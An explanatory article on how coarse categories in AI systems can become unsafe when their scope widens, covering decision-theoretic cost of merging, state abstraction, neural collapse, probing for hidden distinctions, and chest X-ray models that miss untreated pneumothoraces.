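# Coarse categories in AI systems that become unsafe when the system is used more widely

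## When a coarse category is good enough for a task

A coarse category is a set of situations that an AI system treats alike even though they differ in some respect. Every AI system has such categories. A spam filter handles a plumber's invoice and a note from a friend the same way because both belong in the inbox, and the filter doesn't need to distinguish between them to do its job. Problems can start when people give a system new work in which the difference matters. If the same software also begins to answer the mail, it needs to distinguish the plumber from the friend.

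A category here is any set of situations that a system treats alike, even if no one has named it. Most current AI systems acquire their categories through machine learning. Engineers supply many examples, and an automatic procedure called training adjusts the numbers inside a program until its outputs are close to the desired ones. The program is usually a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps. A photograph enters as a grid of brightness values, each stage turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, and the last stage produces an output such as "cat" or "turn left". An input's representation is the pattern of numbers that stands for it inside the network and from which the network computes its output. If two photographs have identical representations, every later stage must treat them identically. The network can also give the same output for photographs with different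 representations, so it can behave coarsely while its internal numbers keep the finer distinction.

A system's scope is the inputs it receives, the actions it can take and the uses people make of its output. A scope change is a widening of any of these beyond what the developers built and tested the system for.

### Merging and proxies

Conflation means treating two different kinds of thing as one. It can happen by merging, as when a smoke alarm makes the same noise for burnt toast as for a burning curtain. It can also happen through a proxy, a property that a system tracks instead of the one that matters because the two went together in its training. For example, a doorman who is supposed to admit only employees might use a company jacket as a proxy for employment and admit anyone wearing one.

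The smoke alarm lacks a boundary, while the doorman has one in the wrong place, so he admits a thief in a borrowed jacket and turns away an employee without one. More experience of the usual kind will not correct him either, because checking jackets and checking employment give the same answer as long as every employee wears the jacket and nobody else does.

Coarse categories are mostly useful, and not all of them should be split. Finton (2018), in *When Do Differences Matter?*, takes the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's idea that an organism gains by ignoring differences irrelevant to its purposes and applies it to learning machines. A machine that distinguishes every state of the world from every other can learn only in very small worlds. Too much detail also does harm. Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning*,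 give the example of a self-driving car that represents the make and model of every other car. It doesn't need this information to drive well, and it may struggle when it meets a make it has never seen. Konidaris (2019) describes a dilemma for any general-purpose agent, which needs rich senses to handle a wide range of problems but can feasibly solve many of them only in a simplified form specific to each problem.

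### The cost of merging

How coarse is too coarse depends on the task, and a little decision theory makes the dependence exact. Let C be a category, s a particular situation in it, and a an action open to the system. Let L(a, s) be the loss, a number for how bad it is to take action a in situation s. A system that cannot see differences inside C has to apply one rule to everything in it, and the best it can do is the action with the lowest average loss. A system that could see them would take the best action for each situation. The cost of merging is the gap between the two averages:

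cost of merging C = min over a of E[L(a, s) | s in C] − E[min over a of L(a, s) | s in C]

Here E[… | s in C] means the average over the situations in C, each weighted by how often it occurs. The system picks one action for the whole category in the left-hand term and a separate action for each situation in the right-hand term. The difference between the two terms is never negative, because a system that can tell the situations apart can always ignore the distinction. It is zero exactly when one action is best for every situation in the category. Decision theorists call this difference the expected value of perfect information, which is the most anyone should pay to find out, before acting, which situation they are in.

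A category is task-adequate when splitting it would not improve any decision in the task. In the formula, the loss from merging is then zero or negligible. Finton uses much the same standard, measuring the importance of a distinction by the reward an agent could lose by ignoring it.

A hypothetical robot carries boxes around a clothing warehouse whose aisles contain people and shop-window mannequins. Its software puts both in a single category, obstacle. When an obstacle blocks the way, the robot can either halt or collide with it. Colliding with a person is terrible and colliding with a mannequin breaks the mannequin, so halting is best in either case. The single category therefore leads the robot to the best choice, whatever the proportion of people to mannequins. The robot does lose time standing in front of mannequins, but splitting the category would not save any of it, because halting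 would still be the best option.

Then the firm fits an arm, and the robot may push obstacles aside. The losses are now these:

| | Person | Mannequin |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | 0 | 1 |
| Push aside | 1,000 | 0 |

If 1 obstacle in 100 is a person, always pushing gives an average loss of 10 per obstacle and always halting gives 0.99, so the best single rule is to halt. A robot that could tell people from mannequins would halt for people, push mannequins and lose nothing, so merging the two into one category adds an average loss of 0.99 per obstacle. The category is no longer adequate, but the failure is mild because the robot is only slower than it could be.

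If 1 obstacle in 2,000 is a person, always halting gives an average loss of just under 1, and always pushing gives 0.5. Pushing is therefore the best single rule, even though the robot then hits every person it meets. Halting becomes the better rule once more than 1 obstacle in 1,001 is a person. Below that rate, a training procedure that minimises average loss would arrive at the pushing rule and keep it, without any malfunction, if its category doesn't distinguish people from other obstacles.

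The average loss from merging fell from 0.99 to 0.5 as the robot went from slow to dangerous. If people were rarer, at 1 in a million, the average loss would be 0.001, which looks negligible, but the robot would still hit every one of them. Deciding whether the loss is small enough to neglect therefore requires more than the average. Someone has to decide whether 1,000 is the right loss to assign to hitting a person, and look at the losses that fall on people separately from those that fall on mannequins.

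### New inputs, new actions, new uses

A change in scope can alter three inputs to the formula: how often each situation occurs, which actions are available, and how much each outcome matters.

New inputs change the proportions of different situations within the category, or add a kind of situation it didn't include before. For example, if the firm moves the robot to a building with fewer people, the best single rule for obstacles changes from stopping to pushing. Or the new building might have stepladders, some with a person at the top, and the software would classify those as obstacles too.

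A new action can make a category too coarse. Before the robot had an arm, none of its decisions depended on whether an obstacle was alive. Once it had one, every decision about an obstacle did, even though the aisles and the camera were the same. But a new action doesn't make a category worse if it suits everything in the category. Suppose the robot also learns to steer around obstacles, with a loss of 0.1 for either kind. Steering around them becomes the best single rule in both buildings, and nobody gets hit. Where 1 obstacle in 100 is a person, the loss from merging the two kinds falls from 0.99 to 0.1.

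A new use can change what depends on a system's output without changing the system. Suppose a warehouse's fire officer starts using a robot's obstacle log to see which aisles have people in them. The robot drives as before and the log is just as accurate, but a rescue crew cannot tell from forty "obstacle" entries in one aisle whether to go there. *A Probabilistic Model Behind Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) gives a more realistic example. Engineers often treat blur in a photograph as noise and prefer representations that ignore it, but with a camera on an autonomous vehicle, it may be better to detect blur, for instance from dirt on the lens, before it becomes severe enough to make the system fail.

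New actions and new uses are easy to miss because a common safeguard does not cover them. Developers often check whether a system's inputs still resemble its training data, but the inputs do not change when the firm fits the arm or the fire officer opens the log, so the check detects nothing. Repeating the original acceptance test does not help either, because the robot still separates obstacles from clear floor well and would pass again.

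### How this differs from shortcut learning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically from it. The intended solution works on both. The paper gives the example of a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The training stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right, so nothing in the training pictures indicated that the network should use shape rather than position. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers removed the link between position and shape, its performance fell to random guessing, because it had learned where the objects were and ignored their shape.

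That is conflation through a proxy, and a change of inputs exposed it. The warehouse robot is different because its obstacle category was the intended solution to the original task. The category may also identify obstacles without error in unfamiliar warehouses. It is therefore not a shortcut by Geirhos and colleagues' definition, yet the robot with an arm is still dangerous. A developer who searches only for shortcuts will miss some unsafe categories.

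A later survey, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024), brings the two ideas closer together by defining a shortcut relative to a task. For a given task, some features of the input are relevant, and a correlation between any other feature and the answer is spurious. A model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on a spurious correlation. The survey's running example is a classifier that sorts photographs into waterbirds and landbirds and tends to go by the background, water or land. The background is spurious if the task is to judge the bird by its own characteristics, but relevant if the task is to classify by habitat, in which case the bird's features are spurious. A change of use can therefore turn a sound basis for a decision into a shortcut, even if the photographs stay the same. However, the definition concerns which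 features a model relies on, so it does not cover a merger that relied on all the right features for its intended task.

### A safe grouping for one reward may be unsafe for another

The warehouse example treats each decision in isolation, but a robot's choice now affects which situation it meets next. Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, have studied how grouping situations affects a whole sequence of decisions. They call this grouping state abstraction. Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman put the existing proposals into one framework in 2006, and David Abel's dissertation, *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), restates that framework.

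The framework ranks five conditions for grouping situations, from strictest to loosest. Under the first, two situations can share a group only if every action earns the same immediate reward in both and leads to the same groups with the same probabilities. The next three compare long-run value, which is the total reward that follows an action, with later rewards counting for less. The second condition requires every action to have the same value in both situations under any policy (a rule for choosing actions). The third requires this only under the best policy. The fourth requires only that the best action be the same in both situations and have the same value. The fifth requires only that the best action be the same. Li, Walsh and Littman proved that every condition except the fifth preserves optimal behaviour.

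Merging two situations can cause a loss even when the same action is best in both. Suppose two rooms each have a chest, one holding ten coins and the other holding one, and the best action in either room is to open the chest. A robot that merges the rooms opens both chests correctly, but in the corridor outside it has a single averaged value for both doors and no basis for choosing between them. The loss from merging is zero when computed inside the rooms because it occurs one decision earlier. Anyone applying the formula to a chain of decisions therefore has to check the choices that lead into a category as well as the choices made within it.

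Small differences can also add up. If the long-run values of two merged situations differ by at most ε for each action, the total loss is at most 2εR/(1 − γ)², where R is the largest possible reward and γ, the discount factor, sets how much future rewards count. With ε at 0.01, R at 1 and γ at 0.9, the bound is 2, and the highest possible total reward is 10. This is a worst case, and the loss will be smaller in most tasks.

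All five conditions depend on reward, either directly or through the values and best actions that depend on it, so a grouping that is safe for one reward may not be safe for another. The dissertation uses the example of a wide hallway with the exit at the far end. Only distance along the hallway matters, so a robot can safely merge all the squares in each row across it. If the reward is instead behind a door in the left-hand wall, the same grouping hides the robot's side-to-side position, which it needs to find the reward.

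Han and Tschiatschek (2021), in *Option Transfer and SMDP Abstraction with Successor Features*, showed in simulation that a grouping made for one task can fail on another. Their agent moved through rooms containing keys, doors and stars. A grouping computed from the values for finding a key was not reusable for finding a star, and groupings based on reward did worse at planning when the new task differed from the one that had produced them. The researchers also grouped situations without reference to reward, using where multi-step actions such as "open door" lead and which features of the world the agent meets on the way. This grouping worked across tasks, though only small artificial worlds were tested. Its guarantee covers tasks whose reward is a weighted sum of features the researchers chose at the start, and the grouping misses any distinction those features leave out. A theorem in *Predictive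 Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a comparable condition. It guarantees that a simplified model made for one task will serve another, provided that the outcomes the model tracks have the same weights in both tasks.

The cautious policy is to keep any distinction that some task might need. In *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, Walsh, Li and Littman apply this policy with a method that solves a sample of tasks and keeps, for future tasks, every feature that at least one of them needed. They note that these features may not be enough if the sample is small or the new task is rare. A change in scope often introduces a task unlike any in the sample.

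### Where a distinction can be lost

When a system treats a person as a mannequin, the distinction between the two was lost somewhere between the scene it observes and the action it takes. This can happen in four places, which need different repairs.

1. It is absent from the input. The robot has only a range sensor at ankle height, and a person's shoe gives the same reading as a mannequin's base. No amount of training will help. The robot needs another sensor.
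2. It is absent from the representation. The camera image shows a face and a moving chest, but the network has discarded those details before it computes its output. Developers have to retrain the network so that its representation keeps them.
3. It is represented but unused. People and mannequins produce different patterns of numbers inside the network, and the stage that chooses between halting and pushing gives the difference no weight. Retraining that last stage may be enough.
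4. It is used but outweighed. Signs of life do lower the network's score for pushing, but something else, such as standing motionless beside a clothes rail, raises it by more. The balance between the two cues has to change.

Behaviour alone often does not show which of these has happened. Geirhos and colleagues describe a picture of a cat whose fur has been replaced by the texture of elephant skin. Standard networks classify it as an elephant, since they rely strongly on texture and largely ignore overall shape. A network could give this answer because it never represented the cat's outline, because it represented the outline but did not use it, or because it used the outline but gave more weight to the texture.

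There is evidence that training erases distinctions a task does not need, and also that it leaves them in place but unused. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) notes that researchers have recovered features unrelated to the training task from image networks. It also notes that networks often lose old abilities when they learn new tasks, which shows that training suppresses or alters at least some features.

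Hüyük and colleagues propose a way to measure part of this. They divide an agent into a recognition stage, which turns images into representations, and a decision stage, which turns representations into actions. Recognition regret is the reward lost because of the representation, even with the best possible decision stage. Decision regret is the further reward lost by the actual decision stage. In a worked example with three situations, the best attainable value is 4.263. A recognition stage that guesses at random a tenth of the time lowers this by 0.271, and a decision stage that acts at random a tenth of the time lowers it by a further 0.312. To estimate the split in a real network, the researchers freeze the recognition stage and retrain the decision stage. Any reward this recovers had been lost in the decision stage, because a distinction was unused or outweighed, while any loss that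 remains points to the representation.

This measurement misses distinctions that are absent from the input. Both regrets are measured against the best score that any agent could reach with the same observations, and a missing sensor lowers that best score. The robot with only an ankle-height range sensor could have zero recognition regret and zero decision regret and still push people over.

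## What a network trained on coarse labels still tells apart

A network trained on coarse labels may have erased a finer distinction or kept it without using it. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) checked which had happened in one case. They trained a network on images without showing it their known finer classes, then looked for those classes inside the network.

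### Ten classes under five labels

The pictures came from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten numbered classes. The researchers merged classes whose numbers differ by five, which left five labels: airplane or dog, automobile or frog, bird or horse, cat or ship, and deer or truck. They trained a ResNet-18, a common image network with 18 layers, on these labels alone. They continued for about 350 epochs (passes through the training pictures), well past the point where the network got every training picture right.

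They then examined the last-layer representations, from which the network computes its output in one final step. The test had four stages:

1. They flattened the representations onto a two-dimensional map that keeps similar ones close together.
2. Within each of the five labels, a clustering program divided the points on the map into two groups, without access to the true classes.
3. They trained a linear classifier, which can only weigh and add up the numbers it receives, to predict a picture's group from its full representation.
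4. They ran this classifier on new pictures and compared its answers with the original ten classes.

The procedure was right more than 93% of the time, about as often as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. The researchers helped it by fixing the number of groups at two per label, and by trying every assignment of groups to class names and keeping the best. The matching matters little, since anyone could name a group after looking at a few of its pictures. Fixing the number of groups matters more, because an auditor usually doesn't know how many kinds of thing a label covers.

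The network's representations of pictures from the same true class drew together early in training, before those of pictures that shared only a label. After 1,000 epochs, the true classes still formed two visible clusters within a label.

### How a collapsed representation can keep a distinction

The result was surprising because of neural collapse, which Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho described in 2020. If training continues after a network has stopped making errors on its training pictures, its last-layer representations of pictures with the same label move towards a single point. If they reached that point, no classifier could use them to separate airplanes from dogs. The network trained on five labels had collapsed by the usual measures.

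Those measures compare the spread within labels with the spread between them. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, use a simple version:

V = (average of ‖h − m_y‖²) / (average of ‖m_y − m‖²)

Here h is a picture's representation, m_y is the average representation for its label y, and m is the average of m_y over all labels. Collapse means V approaches zero.

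V can be small even when the clusters within a label are cleanly separated. Suppose every label average lies 10 units from the overall centre. Each label contains two clusters, 0.1 units either side of its average, each with a spread of 0.01. V is then about 0.0001, which looks like complete collapse. But a linear classifier can separate the two clusters almost perfectly, because the gap between them is twenty times their spread. V is small because it divides by the distance between labels, which doesn't affect how easily a classifier can split a single label.

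The version of the measure that Yang and colleagues used also misses subclasses that differ only in directions where the label averages are the same, however far apart the subclasses are. This is because it divides the spread in each direction by how much the label averages differ in that direction, and leaves out directions in which they do not differ. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) similarly measures collapse in models trained without labels only along the directions that matter for a given decision.

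### What the training objective leaves open

Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues (2026), in *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training*, show exactly what a network misses when its labels are coarse. Classifiers usually learn by minimising the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the right answer. For a network that gives a probability to every fine class, this loss splits into two parts:

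fine loss = coarse loss + within-class loss

Suppose a network is shown a cat and assigns a probability of 0.6 to cat, 0.3 to dog and 0.1 to various vehicles. Its fine loss is −ln 0.6, or 0.51. The coarse loss depends only on the total for animals, so it is −ln 0.9, or 0.11. The remaining loss, about 0.4, is the within-class loss, which comes from confusing the cat with a dog. If the network assigned 0.9 to dog and 0 to cat, its coarse loss would still be 0.11.

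Training on a coarse label that covers both cats and dogs therefore doesn't directly teach the network to separate them. Whether it separates them anyway depends largely on which features it needs for the coarse task. In the five-label experiment, cats shared a label with ships, and dogs shared one with airplanes. To get those labels right, the network had to tell cats from dogs and ships from airplanes, so it needed features of all four. These unusual pairings made the coarse task almost as hard as the original one.

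Yang and colleagues also proved a result for a much simpler case, a network with one hidden layer trained on four well-separated clusters of artificial data with two labels. Under certain conditions on the data and the training, the network's units align more with the cluster centres than with the noise in individual examples, so two clusters with the same label get clearly different representations.

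Such differences are not guaranteed to last. According to *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025), collapse is the best solution for two widely used families of network when training also penalises large weights. The leftover clusters may therefore exist only because ordinary training stops short of the optimum. The clusters also appeared in DenseNet, another image network, but not in VGG, an older design that did not separate the hidden classes even early in training. Yang and colleagues could not explain why.

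### Similar things are harder to recover

The mergers that cause trouble in practice often join things that look alike, such as a person and a mannequin, rather than things as different as an airplane and a dog. Yang and colleagues tried a more natural grouping with CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes in 20 official superclasses of five each. They trained a ResNet-18 on the superclasses and mapped its representations. In one vehicle superclass, the network separated buses, pickup trucks and trains from bicycles and motorcycles, but it mixed bicycles with motorcycles. It also mixed crabs with lobsters. When they merged the same 100 classes at random into 20 groups, the classes inside each group separated much better.

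This evidence comes from two-dimensional maps, and classes that overlap on a map may still be separable in the full representation. In *Investigating the Benefits of Projection Head for Representation Learning*, Xue, Gan and colleagues (2024) also trained a ResNet-18 on the 20 superclasses, then trained a linear classifier on its final representations with the correct 100 labels, which reached 29.7% accuracy. The same representations gave 53.2% accuracy on the superclasses, so guessing among the five classes in the predicted superclass would give about 11%. The network had kept a good deal of the finer distinction, but far less than on CIFAR-10, where recovery was nearly complete.

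Pirovano and colleagues found that the grouping also affects whether fine labels improve accuracy on the coarse task. With small networks, training on cat, dog, car and truck never gave better coarse accuracy than training directly on animals against vehicles. When they grouped cats with trucks and dogs with cars, the fine labels gave better coarse accuracy at every size of training set they tried. A developer who chooses labels by accuracy on the original task therefore has the least reason to collect fine ones when the grouping is natural, which is also when training on coarse labels is most likely to lose the distinctions within each group.

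Coarse labels can also stop a network from learning a feature. In *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?*, Hong, Cui and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with cats and dogs. Ear shape separates most of the pictures, so a network trained on the two labels can do well while learning little about fur. It can then fail on a close-up of fur. If the pictures are labeled by breed instead, each breed's features are common among the pictures with its label, so the network learns them. Hong and colleagues proved this for a two-layer network on artificial data, assuming that common and breed-specific features are unrelated.

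### Transfer from coarse to fine labels

Hui and colleagues found that training pictures with the same label often collapsed toward a single point in a network's representations, but new pictures kept a substantial spread on all five image collections they tested. That spread matters to a developer who wants to reuse the network for a finer task. If ten classes, five under each of two labels, collapsed to exactly two points for new pictures as well, no classifier working from those points could exceed 20% accuracy on the ten classes, because it would have to guess among five every time. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) adds that collapse may not occur in standard training even on the training examples.

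Partial collapse was still associated with worse transfer. Hui and colleagues trained a network to separate animals from objects in CIFAR-10, saved copies at different points, and retrained each copy on eight finer classes. More collapsed copies had lower final accuracy, and the same pattern appeared with handwritten digits, where the first task was to tell odd from even. The more collapsed copies had generally trained for longer, so the experiment does not separate collapse from other effects of long training. Hui and colleagues retrained the whole network because a linear classifier on the frozen representations did much worse. This contrasts sharply with the 93% on Coarse CIFAR-10, and their grouping was a natural one.

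Earlier layers often keep more of the differences between subclasses than later layers do. When Xue and colleagues added a few extra layers to the end of the network during training and removed them afterwards, accuracy on the 100 fine classes was 33.7% just before the extra layers and 29.7% after them. With contrastive training, which pulls together the representations of pictures that share a label and pushes others apart, accuracy was 36.0% before and 25.7% after. Accuracy on the 20 superclasses hardly differed before and after the extra layers, so a check on the original task would not have revealed the loss. Their theory shows how this can happen in a small artificial network, where the weight on a subclass feature falls to zero in the last layer but stays above zero in the one before.

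*Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) compares two parts of one network in the same way. The final part, which is more collapsed, made fewer errors on the original 100 classes than the part before it (12.6% against 15.5%). But across eight other picture collections, its average error was higher (66.4% against 41.9%). These collections contain new pictures and new classes rather than finer labels for the old ones, so the comparison covers a wider change of scope.

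### Large pretrained models

Many developers now start from a large model that someone else has trained on broad data. Gu, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *BioCLIP 2*, trained one on 214 million images of living things, labelled with the names of species and the larger groups they belong to. Those labels don't distinguish a young bird from an adult or a male from a female. The model's representations still separated images by age and sex, and the separation improved as the number of training images rose from 1 million to 214 million.

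The differences within a species lay mostly at right angles to the differences between species. Gu and colleagues showed mathematically that, once species are well separated, their training objective hardly penalises variation in those directions. That leaves room for distinctions the labels ignore, but does not by itself explain why the model learns them. Part of the reason may be that the model started from CLIP, which had learned from captioned images of all kinds, and continued to train on some of those images. But it separated young from adult animals better than CLIP did, so its starting point cannot be the whole explanation.

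How well a probe can detect a distinction in a large model depends partly on where in the network it is applied. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) trained more than 144,000 probes, small classifiers that test whether a representation carries a given distinction, on 15 vision models and 9 language models. They compared the output of the final layer with many other locations in each network. Probes at the best location scored up to 10 percentage points higher than probes at the final output in vision models, and up to 4 points higher in language models. On a set of simple drawings, probes on the vision model DINOv2 scored 59.6% at the final output and 68.0% at the best location.

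In the vision models, the advantage was larger for pictures unlike those in the original training data, and many changes of scope introduce such pictures. The advantage was smaller for models trained on more data. These gains are upper limits because the researchers picked the best location using the test results. An auditor who searches many locations needs separate data to confirm the best one.

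No single layer is best for every model. *Layer by Layer* (2025) found that some intermediate layer of a language model, often one near the middle, beat the last layer on nearly every task. In *LAYERSCOPE* (2026), six of seven video and multimodal models had an intermediate layer that beat the last on at least one task. The best layer varied with the model and the task, and one model did best at its final layer.

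### What an audit can infer

A network with coarse outputs may still represent finer distinctions internally. If an auditor can't find a distinction in the last layer, it may still be present in earlier layers. The auditor should search with new examples, because the differences between training examples collapse more. The search should also test the pair of categories that matters in the new task, since a network that separates buses from bicycles may still confuse bicycles with motorcycles.

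A system may not use a distinction that can be found in its internal numbers. The network trained on five labels gave airplanes and dogs the same answer, even though a linear classifier could separate them using the same numbers. If a developer used that answer to control a brake that should engage for dogs but not for airplanes, the brake would respond the same way to both. Retraining the final step on some correctly labelled pictures could fix that, but for bicycles and motorcycles the developer might have to retrain the earlier layers too.

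## Chest X-rays: treated and untreated collapsed lungs under one label

The researchers who trained a network on five labels had merged the classes themselves, so they knew what each label covered, but developers who work with hospital data often don't. One diagnosis can cover several unrecorded kinds of case, called subgroups, and a model may do far worse on one subgroup than its average score suggests. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) called this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, and they were most worried by the example of collapsed lungs.

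A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse. Some forms lead to heart and lung failure if untreated, according to *Chest X-ray in Emergency Radiology*. *Searching for pneumothorax in x-ray images using autoencoded deep features* notes that the American College of Radiology recommends telling the treating doctors within minutes. A common treatment is a chest drain, a tube inserted through the chest wall to let the air out. The drain is easy to see on an X-ray, and doctors usually take more X-rays while it is in place to check on the lung. A hospital's archive therefore contains many X-rays of patients whose pneumothorax has already been treated.

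### What the label left out

In 2017, the US National Institutes of Health released 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. Software had extracted labels for 14 conditions from the radiologists' written reports, including pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). A report on a patient already being treated with a chest drain can still mention the pneumothorax, and none of the 14 labels was for drains, so treated and untreated patients received the same label. *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations* (Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues, 2023) points out that labels taken from reports may not even match what is visible in the X-ray.

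Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a DenseNet-121, an image network with 121 layers, which another researcher had trained on this collection to reproduce a well-known published model. A radiologist looked through its mistakes and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, who is a radiologist, then relabelled the test images to record whether each pneumothorax had one. In 80% of the positive cases there was a drain, and the model did much better on them:

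| | All cases | With drain | Without drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Share of cases found, if the model also flags half of the negatives | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.85 |

AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen image with the disease higher than a randomly chosen image without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The second row shows that even with a threshold low enough to flag half of the negative images, the model missed 15% of the cases without a drain and only 1% of those with one. When it flagged an image with a drain, it was right 90% of the time, compared with 60% for images without one.

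### From sorting an archive to triage

If a hospital uses the model to search its archive for past cases of pneumothorax, the merged label is tolerable because treated and untreated patients both belong in the results. The search will miss some untreated cases, but that won't make any patient wait longer.

*Automated detection of moderate and large pneumothorax on frontal chest X-rays* (Taylor, Mielke and Mongan, 2018) describes a more urgent use, triage. X-rays can wait in a long queue, and treatment depends on someone reading them in time, so software could move likely pneumothoraces to the front. The purpose is to find patients whom nobody has treated yet. If a hospital moved the DenseNet from the archive to the queue, the network and its label would stay the same, but the network would be weakest on untreated pneumothoraces, which matter most in triage.

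A good average can hide this. Take a hypothetical test set with 1,000 pneumothoraces, 800 with a drain and 200 without, and two models to choose from:

| | Found with drain | Found without drain | Found overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 760 of 800 (95%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 860 (86%) |
| Model B | 800 of 800 (100%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 880 (88%) |

A developer who compares the overall figures will choose B, even though it finds fewer of the untreated patients. Hardly anyone has a drain when they arrive in an emergency department, so B would find about 40% of the pneumothoraces there instead of the 88% in its test report.

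AUC also averages over the two groups. If a test compares both groups with the same negative images, the overall AUC is the mean of the two subgroup AUCs, weighted by each group's share of the positive images. With 80% treated cases at 0.94 and 20% untreated cases at 0.77, that would be 0.91. The published figure is 0.87, perhaps because the study compared the two groups with different negatives, but readers still can't tell from it that the AUC for untreated cases is 0.77.

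### Two faults with different remedies

The label groups together patients with treated and untreated collapsed lungs, and the model uses the chest drain as a proxy for the disease. These are separate faults, and a developer could fix either one and still have the other.

Even a model that detects pneumothorax perfectly, without using drains as a proxy, gives treated and untreated patients the same high score. If four in five of the patients it flags already have a drain, a radiologist working through the queue will open many of their images before reaching someone in danger. Developers can split the category by labelling drains separately, then put images that show a pneumothorax and no drain at the top of the queue. The labelling need not be expensive. Two members of Cheplygina and colleagues' team, neither with medical training, produced usable drain labels for 3,543 images. A detector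 trained on their labels reached an AUC of 0.90 on images that a radiologist had labelled.

Adding a drain detector does not stop the model from using the drain as a proxy for the disease. The model will still miss patients who have a collapsed lung but no drain yet, and will raise false alarms for patients whose lung has re-expanded while the drain is still in. To fix this, developers have to change what the model relies on, either by training it on data in which drains are equally common with and without the disease, or by marking the disease's location in the training images. Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021) took the second approach in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*.

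The gap between 0.94 and 0.77 does not prove that the model relied on drains, because part of it may come from images that are harder to read. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that small untreated pneumothoraces are so subtle that radiologists often miss them. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* tested the same kind of model on pneumothoraces grouped by size. The model did poorly in every size group without drains, and its performance rose as the share of cases with drains increased. Size is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap.

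### Three ways to find a subgroup

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared three methods of finding subgroups, and the drains came to light through the second.

The first is to list the subgroups in advance and label the test images accordingly. The researchers tried this on a hip fracture model with an AUC of 0.994. It found 98.1% of fractures overall, but 91.1% of those in one less common location and 90.0% of those that were hard to see. The last group had only 38 images, of which the model missed about four. They also tested a model trained to separate normal from abnormal X-rays of limbs and joints. Its AUC was 0.91 overall, 0.98 for patients with metal implants and 0.76 for those with worn joints. This was partly because the training labels marked only 60% of the worn joints as abnormal.

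In a controlled experiment with ordinary photographs, the researchers removed three quarters of the dolphins from the training data of a network trained only on broad groups. Accuracy on dolphins fell by 14 percentage points, while accuracy on sea mammals as a whole fell by 4. A list that included dolphins would have exposed the problem. But a list is limited by what its writers know, and a new treatment can make it out of date.

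A radiologist reviewing errors could notice drains that the label list had left out, because error review doesn't require anyone to guess the subgroups beforehand. But the reviewer has to recognise a pattern, and a rare subgroup may produce too few errors to form one, even if each error is serious.

The third method is clustering, which had recovered hidden classes from the network trained on five labels. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues took the last-layer representations of all the test images under one label, sorted them by similarity into two to five groups, and looked for groups with very different error rates. For pneumothorax, 17% of the images in the high-error group showed drains, compared with 84% in the low-error group. Inspecting the network's internals could therefore have pointed to the problem before anyone labelled the drains, although a person would still have had to look at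 the two groups to see what separated them.

Clustering failed on the limb X-rays, where the model was known to be weak on worn joints. Worn joints made up 12% of the high-error group and 8% of the low-error group, too small a difference to draw attention to them. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) gives a general reason to expect some such failures. Training pushes a network to ignore details that don't help with its labels, such as small differences in how a machine takes the picture. Those details can still cause errors, but the images they affect may not form a cluster.

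Looking at a two-dimensional map of a model's representations is even less reliable. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, drew such maps for six models and saw no clear separation of patients by sex, race or age. But small classifiers trained on the full representations could predict these attributes. For one model, MedImageInsight, a linear probe predicted sex with an AUC of 0.98.

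Finding the subgroup matters for fixing the model as well as for testing it. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) observes that methods for improving a model's performance on its worst subgroup usually require knowing which patients belong to it, and hospital records often lack that information.

### Do newer models have the same weakness?

The original result came from an older network design trained on one collection. Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, repeated the test with a similar network trained on a different collection, CheXpert. Every test set had 300 positive and 300 negative images, and only the share of positives with drains varied. The AUC was 0.85 when all the positives had drains, 0.81 when half did and 0.77 when none did. The gap was wider on images from the original collection, where the AUC was 0.81 with drains and 0.66 without.

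Sourget and colleagues tested six foundation models, which are large pretrained models, that had learned by matching X-rays to text. Despite their scale and newer training method, five of them still detected pneumothorax better in patients with drains. The gap ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 on a measure of precision and recall that adjusts for how rare the disease is. The exception, CXR-CLIP, offers little reassurance because it did no better than guessing at pneumothorax on another collection of X-rays.

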